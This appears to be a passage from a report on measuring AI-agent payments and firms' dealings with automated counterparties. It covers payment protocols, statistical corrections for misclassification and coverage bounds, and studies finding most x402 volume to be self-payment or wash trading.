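Under AP2, a shop can be "agentic", meaning that a language model handles its communication or processing. A sample mandate from the first version has a "merchant_agent" field for the name of the shop's software. That field identifies the software that took the order, not who manages the firm. It would be filled in for a family shoe shop with a sales chatbot, and it could be missing for a shop like Andon Market if the shop sold through a plain checkout page.

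The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) mostly concerns the retailer's side of a purchase. Fourez lists it among the protocols that retailers can use to connect with agents more closely than a web form allows. A purchase arranged through ACP still needs a means of payment, and most of the records an outsider might obtain would come from that means of payment.

Some purchases will leave records in several systems. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes on a June meeting, places x402, AP2, ACP and MPP at different layers of a payment and mentions a demonstration in which an agent used AP2 and x402 together. An analyst who added up AP2 mandates and x402 blockchain transfers would count that purchase twice. The overlap may last, since PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026).

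### EMVCo's proposal for card payments

EMVCo, which the large card networks back, maintains the technical specifications for chip cards. EMVCo (2025) announced in November 2025 that it was working on agent payments, and it published a draft framework on 1 September 2026. The draft addresses a problem that a single signed mandate handles badly. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the agent spends $80 at each of four shops, the fourth purchase exceeds the limit, but the card credential is still valid and the fourth shop doesn't know about the other three purchases.

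EMVCo's answer is a shared layer called Intent Services, where a company in the payment chain could register the customer's instruction and others with permission could look it up and update it before, during and after each purchase. The layer would supplement signed records such as those defined by Verifiable Intent, a specification that Mastercard developed with Google. In the grocery example, the issuer could look up the $240 already spent and decline the fourth payment.

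Such a record would also help someone studying autonomy, because it would give them a common format for distinguishing "buy this coffee machine" from "spend $300 a month as you see fit". These instructions sit on different steps of the ladder of counterparties.

EMVCo's Intent Services are only a proposal for now. Comments closed on 30 September, and PYMNTS still described them as proposed in early October. No company has to adopt them. An analyst quoted in Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) called consensus among competing networks "notoriously slow and highly political". A flag on each payment made by an agent is further off. EMVCo (2026) states that it "may consider" an Agentic Transaction Indicator for future publications, along with a way to identify the agent, called Know Your Agent. Both would describe an agent acting for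 a consumer, so neither would mark the seller.

### Who sees what

The table assumes that each scheme works as its designers intend.

| Reader | x402 or MPP payment on a blockchain | Card payment with an agent token | AP2 mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Wallet addresses, amount, time; for an MPP session, only the steps on the blockchain | Nothing | Nothing |
| The payment network | Only the public record | The registered agent, the card, the shop, the amount | The Payment Mandate, if the credential provider shares it |
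| The card issuer | Only the public record | The cardholder, the shop, the amount; the agent's involvement, if the network passes it on | Signals of an agent's presence, if the payment message carries them |
| The merchant | The public record, plus the request and what it sold | The order and the token; limits and autonomy data, if it has built the connection | The basket, the relevant conditions, and whose key signed |
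| The facilitator | The public record, plus its own log of payments it checked | No role | No role, unless the payment uses x402 |
| A supervisor with legal powers | The public record, plus customer files at regulated wallet providers | What it can lawfully demand from issuers, networks and shops | Whatever the parties have kept |

Readers with access to more payments get less detail about each one. Anyone can download years of x402 transfers, but the records don't show who made them. A shop that accepts AP2 mandates knows whether a person approved each basket, but only for its own customers.

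Agent tokens and AP2 keys can identify the buying agent, while a bare x402 or MPP transfer identifies only a wallet. None of these records shows whether an AI manages the seller. Suppose Luna uses an agent token to buy greeting cards from a stationery shop that another AI runs. The network records that a registered agent bought something from a stationery shop on Andon Labs' account. The record would be identical if a person managed the stationery shop, or if a human manager ran Andon Market and had an agent reorder the cards. So even the network that carried the payment cannot identify it as a deal between two AI-run firms. To find such deals, an analyst would need a list of AI-run firms from another source and would have to match both parties against it.

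### What wider access would take

The card networks hold the most useful data for estimating total purchases by agents. They could publish, say every quarter, the number and value of purchases made with agent tokens, broken down by type of shop and whether a person was present. A handful of companies could produce these figures from records they need to keep anyway, without disclosing customers' names. The figures would also show growth that a single firm's books cannot. But the networks would need to agree on what to count, which EMVCo's indicator would settle if it existed. The totals would also omit purchases by agents that use ordinary cards, and they wouldn't show how much of any particular firm's trade is with AI-run counterparties.

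Published totals can reveal a single firm's sales. If a town has two florists that accept agent payments and a network publishes their combined sales, each florist can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The publisher can guard against this by merging florists with other shops or leaving out small groups, but the table becomes less detailed. The networks also compete for agents' business and may regard their own totals as trade secrets. A central bank or statistical office could collect the figures privately and publish only the sum, but if two networks dominate, each could still subtract its own figure and estimate the other's.

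Statistical offices could instead survey firms directly. They might ask what share of last month's purchases software made without anyone approving them, and whether AI systems make the routine decisions on stock, prices or staff. The second question would help show whether AI runs the firm itself, which payment records miss. A survey can also cover invoices and bank transfers, and a proper sample would represent firms that don't use x402.

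A manager answering a survey may not know which suppliers accept orders automatically, and a firm that has drifted from human direction is the least likely to have someone who can answer well. At an AI-run shop, the AI might fill in the form. Firms may also worry that a candid answer would reach a lender or a rival. Statistical offices usually address this concern by promising to use answers only for statistics, which prevents them from passing a worrying answer to a supervisor. So a survey could measure how common AI-run firms are, but it wouldn't help anyone deal with a particular one.

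A supervisor with legal powers could examine a single firm in detail by asking its bank, its processor and its larger suppliers for the same month's records, matching the two sides of each deal, and checking whose key signed. No other reader can do this across companies. The main obstacle is jurisdiction. Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable observed that companies are building much of the infrastructure for machine payments outside the scope of payments regulation, and that national rules apply to payments that cross borders. They cited the Indian Supreme Court's prohibition on exporting personal data as one constraint on such systems. Existing anti-money-laundering tools can follow funds from wallet to wallet, but software can create millions of wallets in seconds and an agent may exist only briefly. The participants also had no agreed definition of an agent, which makes it hard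 to write a request that every company would interpret the same way.

The confidentiality objection is also strongest here. Mandates record what people buy and on what conditions, and AP2 splits them so that no company sees more than it needs. A supervisor who collected both halves for every purchase would undo that protection for millions of shoppers to study a few firms. Requiring grounds for suspicion before collecting the data would limit the damage, but then the supervisor couldn't use the counterparty share to find suspicious firms.

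Narrower requests would ease the conflict. A supervisor could ask a bank to count the purchases a firm made with agent tokens and report only the total. AP2 mandates use a signature format that lets the holder reveal some fields and withhold others. A wallet provider might therefore be able to disclose the shop's name and the type of key used to sign without revealing the shopper's other conditions, but only for mandates it had kept.

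## How to calculate a firm's share of dealings with automated counterparties

If a bank told a supervisor how many purchases a firm made with agent tokens, the supervisor would learn how far the firm had automated its own buying. The counterparty share concerns the other side of each deal. It is a fraction:

counterparty share = transactions with automated counterparties ÷ all transactions in the same period

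A firm's share of dealings with automated counterparties depends on what counts as a transaction and who counts as the counterparty. These choices can move the share from near 0% to near 100%, so an analyst should make them before looking at the data.

### What goes into the fraction

Purchases and sales need separate shares. Suppose a café places 40 orders with suppliers in a month, 38 of them through websites whose software accepts them without a clerk. It also sells 3,000 coffees to people at the counter. Its share is 95% for purchases, zero for sales, and just over 1% for the two combined. Almost any firm that buys online will have a high purchase share, so a high figure is a poor sign of anything unusual. The sales share bears more directly on decoupling, because it concerns whether people are choosing to buy what the firm makes. Payment records are also better suited to measuring the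 sales share, since they mostly identify the buyer's agent.

A firm's share of dealings with automated counterparties can be high by count and low by value. Suppose a data company sells 99,000 lookups to software at one cent each and negotiates 100 contracts worth $10,000 each with human buyers. By count, 99.9% of its sales are to automated counterparties. By value, the lookups bring in $990 out of about $1 million, or 0.1%. Losing all the software buyers would barely reduce the company's income, so a lender would want the share by value. The share by count is a better guide to how many deals go through with no person on the other side, but it is easier to distort because it depends on billing practices such as bundled payment sessions.

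Many deals also pass through an intermediary. When a restaurant receives an order from a delivery app, the app's software sends it, but the diner chose the meal. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that in x402 payments, the blockchain lists the facilitator as the transaction's sender, but the payer is whoever signed the authorisation. An analyst who counted senders would conclude that a few facilitators bought everything. A sensible rule is to count the party whose decision committed the money. Under this rule, the restaurant's counterparty is the diner, but if a wholesaler buys a factory's stock at its own risk, the factory's counterparty is the wholesaler, whoever eventually buys the goods.

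The analyst must also choose whether to count all automated counterparties or only AI-run ones, and the two counts require different evidence. Financial regulators faced a similar choice when they tried to measure high-frequency trading, in which firms use algorithms to trade shares on their own account and hold them very briefly.

### How a regulator counted fast traders

In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) measured this activity for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator. They applied two methods to all order messages and trades in 100 stocks on 12 trading venues in May 2013, about 456 million messages and 10.5 million trades.

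The first method classified trading by type of firm. The researchers used company websites, press articles, industry events and sometimes supervisors' knowledge to identify groups whose main business was high-frequency trading. They found 20 among 394 and counted all of those groups' trading as high-frequency. The second method classified trading by behaviour, and counted a group's trading in a stock as high-frequency if the fastest tenth of its order changes and cancellations in that stock took under 100 milliseconds.

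| Share of activity in the sample | By type of firm | By behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Investment banks account for most of the gap. They did 61% of all trading by value, and about a third of that was fast enough to count under the second method, but none of them was on the list of high-frequency firms. An analyst who counted only AI-run counterparties would likewise miss most automated deals, because those come from firms that people manage.

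Bouveret and colleagues presented the first method, which classifies trading by type of firm, as a lower bound and the second, which classifies it by behaviour, as a likely upper bound. This is reasonable for the whole sample but fails on the Milan exchange, where the first method gave 25% of value and the second gave 20%. Some high-frequency firms also trade slowly in some stocks, and the first method counts that trading while the second leaves it out. On the Spanish exchange the figures were 0% and 32%. No firm on the list was a direct member there, but a listed firm could have traded through someone else's membership. Because of this intermediary problem, the 0% is not evidence that listed firms did no trading there.

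The result depended as much on the cut-off as on the method. When the researchers raised the cut-off from 50 to 500 milliseconds, the share by value rose from 37% to 60%. They also tried defining "fast" relative to other orders on the same venue. The share then ranged from 1% to 78%, depending on where they drew the line and whether a firm that was fast in one stock counted as fast in all of them. The researchers had complete records of the market they were studying, while an outsider measuring agent payments has far less data. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, also uses a strict and a permissive test to bracket how much x402 commerce comes from AI agents.

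### Correcting for wrong labels

Once an analyst has fixed a definition, the labels will still contain mistakes. Some automated partners will pass as human, and some people will look like software. If the analyst knows how often each mistake happens, simple algebra can correct the total without identifying which labels are wrong. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from four quantities, which for trade would be:

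- f, the fraction of visible deals that the analyst's method flags as automated
- s, the chance that the method flags a deal whose counterparty is automated
- q, the chance that it leaves a deal unflagged when the counterparty is human
- p, the true fraction of visible deals that are with automated counterparties

The flagged deals consist of automated ones that the method caught and human ones that it flagged by mistake:

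f = s × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (f + q − 1) ÷ (s + q − 1)

Suppose a method flags 10% of visible deals as automated (f = 0.10), detects 80% of automated deals (s = 0.80) and correctly classifies 95% of human deals (q = 0.95). The estimated automated share is then p = (f + q − 1) ÷ (s + q − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. In 1,000 visible deals, about 67 are automated, and the method flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 human deals, for a total of 100 flags. Nearly half the flags are false, even though the method classifies about 95% of human deals correctly, because human deals far outnumber automated ones.

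Two firms with the same flagged fraction can have quite different shares of automated orders. The shop in the earlier example received 1,000 orders, of which 260 were automated and 100 carried an agent's signature. Only 60 of the 260 automated orders were signed, so s is 23%. People had approved the other 40 signed orders, so q is 94.6%. With these values, the formula corrects the flagged 10% to the true share of 26%.

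The formula breaks down when s equals 1 − q, because the method then flags human and automated deals equally often, so its flags carry no information. Close to that point, small errors in s or q produce large errors in p. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the method flagged only 3% of deals and the analyst assumed that q was 95%, p would be −2.7%. Edwards and colleagues treat such results as a useful warning that the assumed error rates can't be right, since a method that wrongly flags 5% of human deals should flag more than 3% of all deals.

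The hard part is finding s and q, which requires a set of cases where the truth is known and that resemble the cases under study. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with HIV tests of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowers that share to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the corrected estimate's variance comes from the separate study that supplied the error rates, which included only 32 people known to be uninfected.

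The equivalent for commerce would be a few hundred deals, each labeled by whether a person on the other side approved it. No such dataset exists for agent payments. Ling and colleagues report that they had no reliable labels to separate genuine x402 demand from manufactured payments, and approval labels would be even harder to get.

Detection rates measured in a laboratory are a partial substitute. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven AI browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Their classifier used typing, scrolling, mouse movements and browser details, and detected all seven agents. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. So s depends heavily on the tool, and it may fall over time if agents learn to move a mouse more like a person. If those seven agents placed equal numbers of a shop's agent orders, Cloudflare's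 s would be about 14%. With q still at 95%, a flagged fraction of 10% would imply that 54% of visible deals were automated, eight times the 6.7% above.

A detector of agents can also flag purchases that a person approved, because an agent that shows its user the basket and waits for approval moves the mouse in the same way as one that doesn't. Approved purchases don't count as dealings with automated counterparties, so flagging them lowers q however well the detector recognises software.

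### When most of the trade is out of sight

The correction applies only to deals that the analyst can see. Let c be the fraction of the firm's trade that is visible. The share for the whole firm is then

share = c × p + (1 − c) × u

where u is the automated fraction of the unseen trade. Without further information, u could be anything from 0 to 1, so the share lies between c × p and c × p + (1 − c).

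With p at 6.7% and c at 0.20, the firm's true share could be anywhere from 1.3% to 81.3%. Of 1,000 deals, the analyst sees 200, of which about 13 are automated. The other 800 could all be with people or all with machines. A firm with a true share of 30% would have the same records if 287 of its 800 unseen deals were automated.

The width of this range is 1 − c for any value of p, so a better classifier can't narrow it. If the analyst can only place s between 0.70 and 0.90 and q between 0.92 and 0.98, then p, the share among visible deals, could be anywhere from 2.4% to 11.8%. The range for the whole firm would then be 0.5% to 82.4%, less than two percentage points wider than before. Raising coverage from 20% to 60% with the original classifier would give a range of 4% to 44%, half the original width.

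Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, found the same pattern early in the pandemic. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020, so even with a perfectly accurate test, the data alone would have left a range for the infection rate more than 99 percentage points wide. *Evaluating Policies Early in a Pandemic* (2020), which built on their approach, found that its ranges changed little under different reasonable assumptions about how many infections the tests missed.

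Accuracy matters more than coverage once coverage is nearly complete. At c = 0.95, the unseen trade adds only five points to the range, while the uncertainty about s and q described above adds about nine. ESMA was in this position, with full records but a disputed definition. Most outsiders studying a firm's trade with agents are much closer to Illinois's position.

Coverage has to use the same unit as the share. If an analyst sees all 99,000 of the data company's one-cent lookups and none of its contracts, coverage is 99.9% by count but 0.1% by value, and the share by value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. An outsider also needs the firm's total trade to calculate c. Published accounts usually give sales in money and rarely the number of deals, so coverage by value is easier to estimate. If c is uncertain, using its lowest plausible value avoids making the range too narrow.

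Low coverage can also be a reason to publish no figure. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) scored 330 online merchants on how well an AI agent could use their websites. It reported each score with upper and lower bounds, and ranked only the 115 merchants for which there was enough evidence.

### Why the visible deals are not a random sample

Whether a deal is visible depends on which payment method somebody chose and whether somebody declared an agent, so the visible deals are not a random draw from all the firm's deals. If they were, an analyst could set u equal to p and report 6.7%, with some allowance for chance.

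A sample drawn from one payment method can make a firm's automated share look too high or too low. Software makes most x402 payments, so a firm's blockchain records will probably contain a larger share of automated deals than the rest of its trade. But when a wholesaler takes supermarket orders through electronic data interchange, nearly all of those orders are automatic, and they are usually paid by bank transfer. An analyst who saw only the wholesaler's card sales to corner shops would miss them and find a low share.

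Some firms gain by declaring their agents. A declared agent can buy from shops that admit only registered agents, and its purchases may come with clearer rules for disputes. A young company may also want to show investors that it has many agent customers. Ling and colleagues point out that x402 payments cost almost nothing to generate because the facilitator covers the blockchain fee. A seller can therefore raise its measured share by generating such payments.

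Other firms gain by not declaring that their agents are automated. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent visitors that identified themselves as automated to four large merchants, and three refused them at the pages showing their offers. At 105 of another 555 merchant sites, the declared visitors couldn't read even the home page. The researchers didn't use an ordinary browser for that larger survey, so they couldn't tell how many of the 105 would have let in the same software undeclared. Still, these results give developers little reason to declare their agents. Wang and colleagues note that many browsing agents run in a standard browser on the user's own computer, so their browser name and network address look like a person's even if the developer does nothing to hide them.

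The law is unsettled on whether agents must identify themselves. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that in August 2026 a US federal appeals court vacated a retailer's preliminary injunction against a shopping agent that worked inside its customers' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's choice not to identify the agent to the site.

Measuring the share could change what firms declare. If lenders began charging more to firms with a counterparty share above 50%, a firm at 55% could ask its largest automated customers to stop signing their orders, or to move them from a public blockchain to monthly invoices. Its measured share would fall while its trade stayed the same. Firms with the most to hide would have the strongest incentive to do this.

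### What narrows the range

An analyst can narrow the range by getting more records or by making assumptions about the unseen trade. Making assumptions is easier, but stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible. The economist Charles Manski named this the Law of Decreasing Credibility, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes it. The table applies several options to the firm with 20% coverage. The figures for the second source and for similar firms are invented.

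| What the analyst adds | Range for the firm's share | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% to 81.3% | No assumption about the unseen trade |
| A second source covering another 30% of deals, of which 40% turn out to be automated | 13.3% to 63.3% | Access to the records, and the work of removing deals that appear in both |
| Similar firms with open books, where 5% to 40% of such deals are automated | 5.3% to 33.3% | The firm may be unlike its peers |
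| Unseen deals are at least as automated as visible ones | 6.7% to 81.3% | Wrong if agents mostly use the visible payment methods |
| Unseen deals are no more automated than visible ones | 1.3% to 6.7% | Wrong if the firm has automatic orders outside the records |
| Automated deals are neither much more nor much less likely to be visible (a factor of three in the odds) | 3.2% to 15.5% | Nobody has measured the factor |
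| Unseen deals are just like visible ones | 6.7% | Ignores every reason firms have for choosing |

Of the additions described here, only a second source supplies data that was missing. It also helps with classification. Where a card network and a shop both hold records of the same deals, the analyst can compare their labels, and any disagreement means at least one label is wrong. Adding a second source can change the estimated share substantially, as it does in the table, which is a reason to distrust any figure based on only one.

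Using similar firms to estimate a firm's missing data is riskier than it looks. Firms that let researchers see all their books are likely to have someone in charge of them, and a firm that has drifted from human direction may not. Researchers would then use well-supervised firms to estimate the missing data for the firms that people worry about.

An assumption about the direction of bias can greatly narrow the range of possible estimates, but analysts need a good reason for it. In spring 2020, people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known COVID case to get a test, so Manski and Molinari assumed that the infection rate was at least as high among people who were tested as among those who weren't. This cut their range for the infection rate in Illinois from nearly the full 0–100% scale to between 0.1% and 51.7%. A researcher counting purchases by AI agents might similarly argue that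 records designed for agents would include more of those purchases than other records do. The argument is much weaker for automated counterparties in general, because many automatic orders never appear in those records.

The assumption that unseen deals are no more automated than visible ones also makes the classifier important again, because the top of the range is then p, which depends entirely on s and q. With the uncertain error rates used earlier, p would move from 6.7% to 11.8%.

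Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, offers a way to assume something about the strength of the bias as well as its direction. Let k be the odds that an automated deal is visible divided by the odds that any other deal is. Adapted from infections to trade, his formula gives

share = p × [1 + (k − 1) × c × (1 − p)] ÷ [k × (1 − p) + p]

When k is 1, the visible deals are a fair sample and the share equals p. When k is 3, automated deals are over-represented among the visible ones and the share falls to 3.2%. When k is one third, it rises to 15.5%. This method lets a critic see the assumption and substitute another number. Stoye objects that the range Manski and Molinari chose for the reliability of negative tests had the hidden consequence that no data could have brought their upper bound for infections below 40%. An analyst of trade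 would make the same mistake by assuming that, for example, at least a tenth of unflagged deals are automated, because the measured share could then never reach zero, even for a firm with no automated counterparties.

These ranges are most limiting when the measure is used for its original purpose, detecting a rising share. A rise is certain without further assumptions only if the bottom of this year's range is above the top of last year's. If coverage, c, is the same in both years, the visible share must have risen by more than (1 − c) ÷ c. That is 11 percentage points at 90% coverage and 100 points at 50%, so if half or less of the trade is visible, the records alone cannot prove a rise.

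Manski and Molinari could use data from other dates to tighten each estimate because the fraction of people who have ever caught a disease can't fall. An analyst can't tighten estimates of a counterparty share in the same way, because that share can fall. The analyst could instead assume that coverage and the bias in what is visible stayed the same from one year to the next. A rise in the visible share would then mean a real rise, even if its size remained uncertain. This assumption is least plausible while firms are still switching payment methods and deciding whether to declare their agents.

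## What measurements of agent payments have found so far

Most attempts to measure agent payments have looked at x402, because anyone can read its settlements on a public blockchain. The most detailed is a July 2026 preprint by Ling and colleagues, who examined x402 payments on the Base blockchain from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents. Their main finding is that most of these payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. People in the industry had taken counts of this size as proof that AI agents were already trading with each other on a large scale.

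### Which transfers are x402 payments

The blockchain doesn't record the web request that makes a transfer an x402 payment, and services unrelated to x402 use the same kind of signed authorisation to move stablecoins. The measured total therefore depends on the rule for identifying x402 payments. Ling and colleagues found a total of $772 million when they counted every transfer made with this kind of authorisation, and $42.3 billion when they counted everything sent by the addresses that submit such transfers. The second total is larger because some of those addresses also move large sums for other purposes.

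They settled on counting transfers where the payer had signed this kind of authorisation and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it, which gave the $44.1 million. The list of facilitators came from a commercial index and a community-run one, which agreed on 29 of the 30 names. The study would miss any facilitator absent from both indexes, but their agreement suggests that few large ones are.

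### Why honest customers look like bots

Investigators have long spotted fake activity on crypto exchanges and in online advertising by looking for accounts that act around the clock at regular intervals, pay identical amounts, or all got their money from one source. An honest x402 customer may do all of these things. If the café's agent checks the wheat price every hour and pays half a cent each time, its payments are regular and identical. If the café rents its agent's wallet from a provider, the provider probably tops up thousands of customers' wallets from one account, as someone funding a crowd of fake customers would.

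Across the network, 73% of paying wallets were active on only one day. Among the wallets that Ling and colleagues tied to suspicious groups, the figure was about 2%, because the operators kept reusing them. Being active for only one day is therefore not a sign that a wallet is fake.

One test that still works is whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control. A real seller keeps its revenue or spends it elsewhere, while the seller's wallet in a wash-trading loop sends the money back to whoever funded the buyers. Ling and colleagues therefore traced the payments, the transfers that funded the payers' wallets, and the transfers out of the sellers' wallets. They grouped wallets together if they shared a funder that sent money almost exclusively to that group, or if their addresses shared a pattern of characters too unlikely to be chance. They didn't link wallets through exchanges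 and other widely used sources, because that would have treated everyone who withdrew money from the same exchange as one operator.

They then sorted every settlement into one of three classes.

| Class | What the records show | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or all the money stayed inside a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | The payer and the seller belong to one linked group, but some money left it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
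| Unattributed | No link found between the payer and the seller | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Nearly all the fictitious settlements came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times, mostly in November 2025. The three wallets stopped within two seconds of each other. The rest came from other wallets that paid themselves and from four closed groups, which passed about $779,000 around without any of it leaving.

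The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address. The address took in $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the funder. Because a little money left the group, the researchers classed these payments as internal, not fictitious. They make no claim about anyone's intent, and the payments could be innocent. For example, a company that runs agents for paying customers might move its own money between its wallets to track usage. Those transfers would be bookkeeping, so they still shouldn't count as trade between independent parties.

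A shared funder is fairly weak evidence by itself that payments are internal. However, the three largest groups, which make up 80% of the internal class, each show at least one further sign, such as money flowing back to the funder or most payers starting on the same day. If every group without a second sign were genuine trade, the combined share of fictitious and internal settlements would fall from 85% to 72%.

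### How much of the trade is independent

Ling and colleagues estimate that independent trade over the 280 days was between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure counts all trade they couldn't prove fictitious, including any by the internal groups. The lower figure counts only unattributed money that reached sellers listed in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, the main public one. Another $12.6 million of unattributed money went to recipients the researchers couldn't identify. These may be private services with real customers, or more wallets belonging to the same operators.

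The lower figure, $187,861, is uncertain in both directions. The researchers point out that finding no link between a payer and a seller doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Some sellers may have bought from themselves through wallets that no rule caught, in which case independent trade could be lower. Services outside the catalogue could also push it well above that figure. I'd read $187,861 as the part of the trade with the best evidence, not as a guaranteed minimum.

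They also tried to narrow the gap by studying how unattributed payers behave. Seven people labelled 500 payers as genuine, manufactured or unclear from summaries of their activity, and the researchers trained three models on the clear cases. At least two of the three models flagged 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. But the labellers faced the problem described above. If they took machine-like behaviour as a sign of fakery, the models learned to do the same and would flag honest agents too. The researchers therefore left this estimate out of their bounds.

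The time of day at which payers are active is a better clue to who is behind the payments. For each payer with at least 50 settlements, Ling and colleagues measured how strongly activity rose and fell over 24 hours, where zero means a constant rate. The median was 0.08 for payers in the fictitious class, 0.12 for those in internal groups, and 0.79 for customers of catalogued services with no known operator. So the payments most likely to be real purchases follow a daily cycle. This fits software that people start while they are working, such as a research tool that buys data when its user asks a question. It doesn't show whether the user approved each payment, but it is some evidence against the idea that the market runs regardless of whether people are awake.

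### How much of it comes from AI agents

Ling and colleagues examined whether money reached an independent party, while Hodge, in the September 2026 analysis for TRM Labs, examined whether the payer was an AI agent, since any script can make an x402 payment and leave the same record. TRM sells blockchain analysis, and the article ends with a call for better monitoring of agent payments, the kind of product TRM offers. But the article's estimate of agent trade is very low, which doesn't help anyone who wants to present the market as large.

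The analysis covers three blockchains (Base, Solana and Polygon) from May 2025 and begins with $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements. Three screens remove activity that doesn't look like commerce:

- payments from an address to itself
- bulk flows that come from only one or two payers
- all payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers

These screens leave $25.62 million, about half of the original sum. Hodge then applied two tests for agents. The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in amount. The strict test also requires that the pattern lasted for months, and that the payer either appeared in the ERC-8004 registry or bought from more than one seller. Payers that pass the strict test account for 0.6% of the screened value, or roughly $154,000 over more than a year. Those that pass the permissive test account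 for 7.5%, or roughly $1.9 million.

Requiring amounts to vary removes many payers from the count. The requirement is meant to separate agents, which shop around, from scripts, which repeatedly call one service at one price. Hodge concedes that this may undercount agents, because many may have a single job. The café's agent would fail the test if it only ever bought the wheat price. Ling and colleagues regard fixed, tiny payments as normal for an honest agent, whereas under this test they are grounds for exclusion. The test can also count scripts as agents, since a simple script that buys differently priced items would pass the permissive version.

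The screens also have a gap, because Hodge doesn't describe grouping wallets by who funded them. A fleet like lnpay's, with 337 wallets paying one address, involves no self-payment, has far more than two payers and gives the seller more than ten buyers, so it would seem to pass all three screens. Some of the $25.62 million may therefore be traffic that Ling and colleagues would call internal. If so, agents' share of the real commerce would be higher than Hodge's percentages, though the agents' dollar total would not change.

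The similarity between Hodge's $154,000 and the $187,861 of Ling and colleagues is probably a coincidence rather than confirmation of either figure. Hodge's figure could include payments between an operator's own wallets, and Ling and colleagues' could include purchases by ordinary scripts. The figures also cover different blockchains and periods.

Neither study measures trade with automated counterparties as such. Hodge's tests try to exclude fixed scripts, even though these are automated counterparties. The tests could also include an agent whose user approves every purchase, which would not count as an automated counterparty.

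### Three figures for one month

Three estimates of x402 trade over the same 30 days circulated earlier in 2026. According to Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the website x402.org. Allium, which sells blockchain data, estimated about $3 million. Lucas Shin of Artemis, another data company, got $1.6 million after removing wallets that paid themselves or cycled funds between addresses. Levine, a partner at the venture capital fund a16z crypto, argues that the infrastructure that companies are building matters more than the current total.

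Levine doesn't explain the gap between $24 million and $3 million. Ling and colleagues' results under rival rules show that a loose definition could easily produce it. The table puts the figures on a common scale. The first three cover the same 30 days. Ling and colleagues' figures are averages over 280 days that included a very busy November and December, and Hodge's is a monthly figure for 2026.

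| Source | What the figure covers | Dollars per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| x402.org, through Bloomberg | Payments reported by the protocol's website | $24 million |
| Allium | Payments found on the blockchain | $3 million |
| Artemis | Payments left after removing wash trades | $1.6 million |
| Ling and colleagues | All x402 payments on Base | $4.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Upper bound for independent trade | $2.2 million |
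| Ling and colleagues | Independent trade with the best evidence | $20,000 |
| Hodge | Payments that look like an agent's | $5,000 to $11,000 |

Artemis's figure falls just below the upper bound for independent trade, which is reassuring, but outsiders can't check the filter behind it because Artemis keeps the rules secret so that projects can't evade them. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that the filter marked an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and 90% on the worst day.

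Four Pillars then looked into a surge that the filter had mostly let through. In the last two weeks of January, about 2.2 million of the 3.6 million transactions that Artemis considered real took place on Polygon. Four Pillars collected the Polygon payments itself and found that 30 new wallets had made 92% of them. Almost every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address. The wallets sent payments at a steady rate day and night, then nearly stopped on 1 February. The address belongs to a platform called AIsa, which charges agents a fee each time they collect data from sites such as X.

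Four Pillars couldn't decide whether this was a large test of a real service or an attempt to inflate the numbers. Ling and colleagues cite a page on lnpay's website titled "AIsa Payment Gateway" as an example of how legitimate wallet providers fund their customers' agents. Judging by the name, the platform is probably connected to the operator whose money went in a circle on Base. That makes inflation more plausible but doesn't settle the matter.

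### Why anyone would fake a one-cent payment

Faking x402 payments costs very little. The facilitator pays the blockchain fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million settlements, or about a quarter of a cent each. A second method of sampling the fees gave $143,000. An operator who pays itself needs some money to pass around, but gets nearly all of it back. The lnpay payments, 23% of everything on Base, left the group only $6,917 short.

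The rewards are less direct. Public indexes such as x402scan rank services by the number of payments they complete, so a service with millions of payments looks popular to developers and investors. Some crypto tokens are also marketed on the volume of x402 traffic, so their holders have a reason to want more of it. A token called PING drove the first big rise in that traffic, in October 2025, because buyers had to make an x402 payment to create units of it. Hodge likewise found that most identifiable x402 commerce in late 2025 was speculation, much of it apparently on such tokens.

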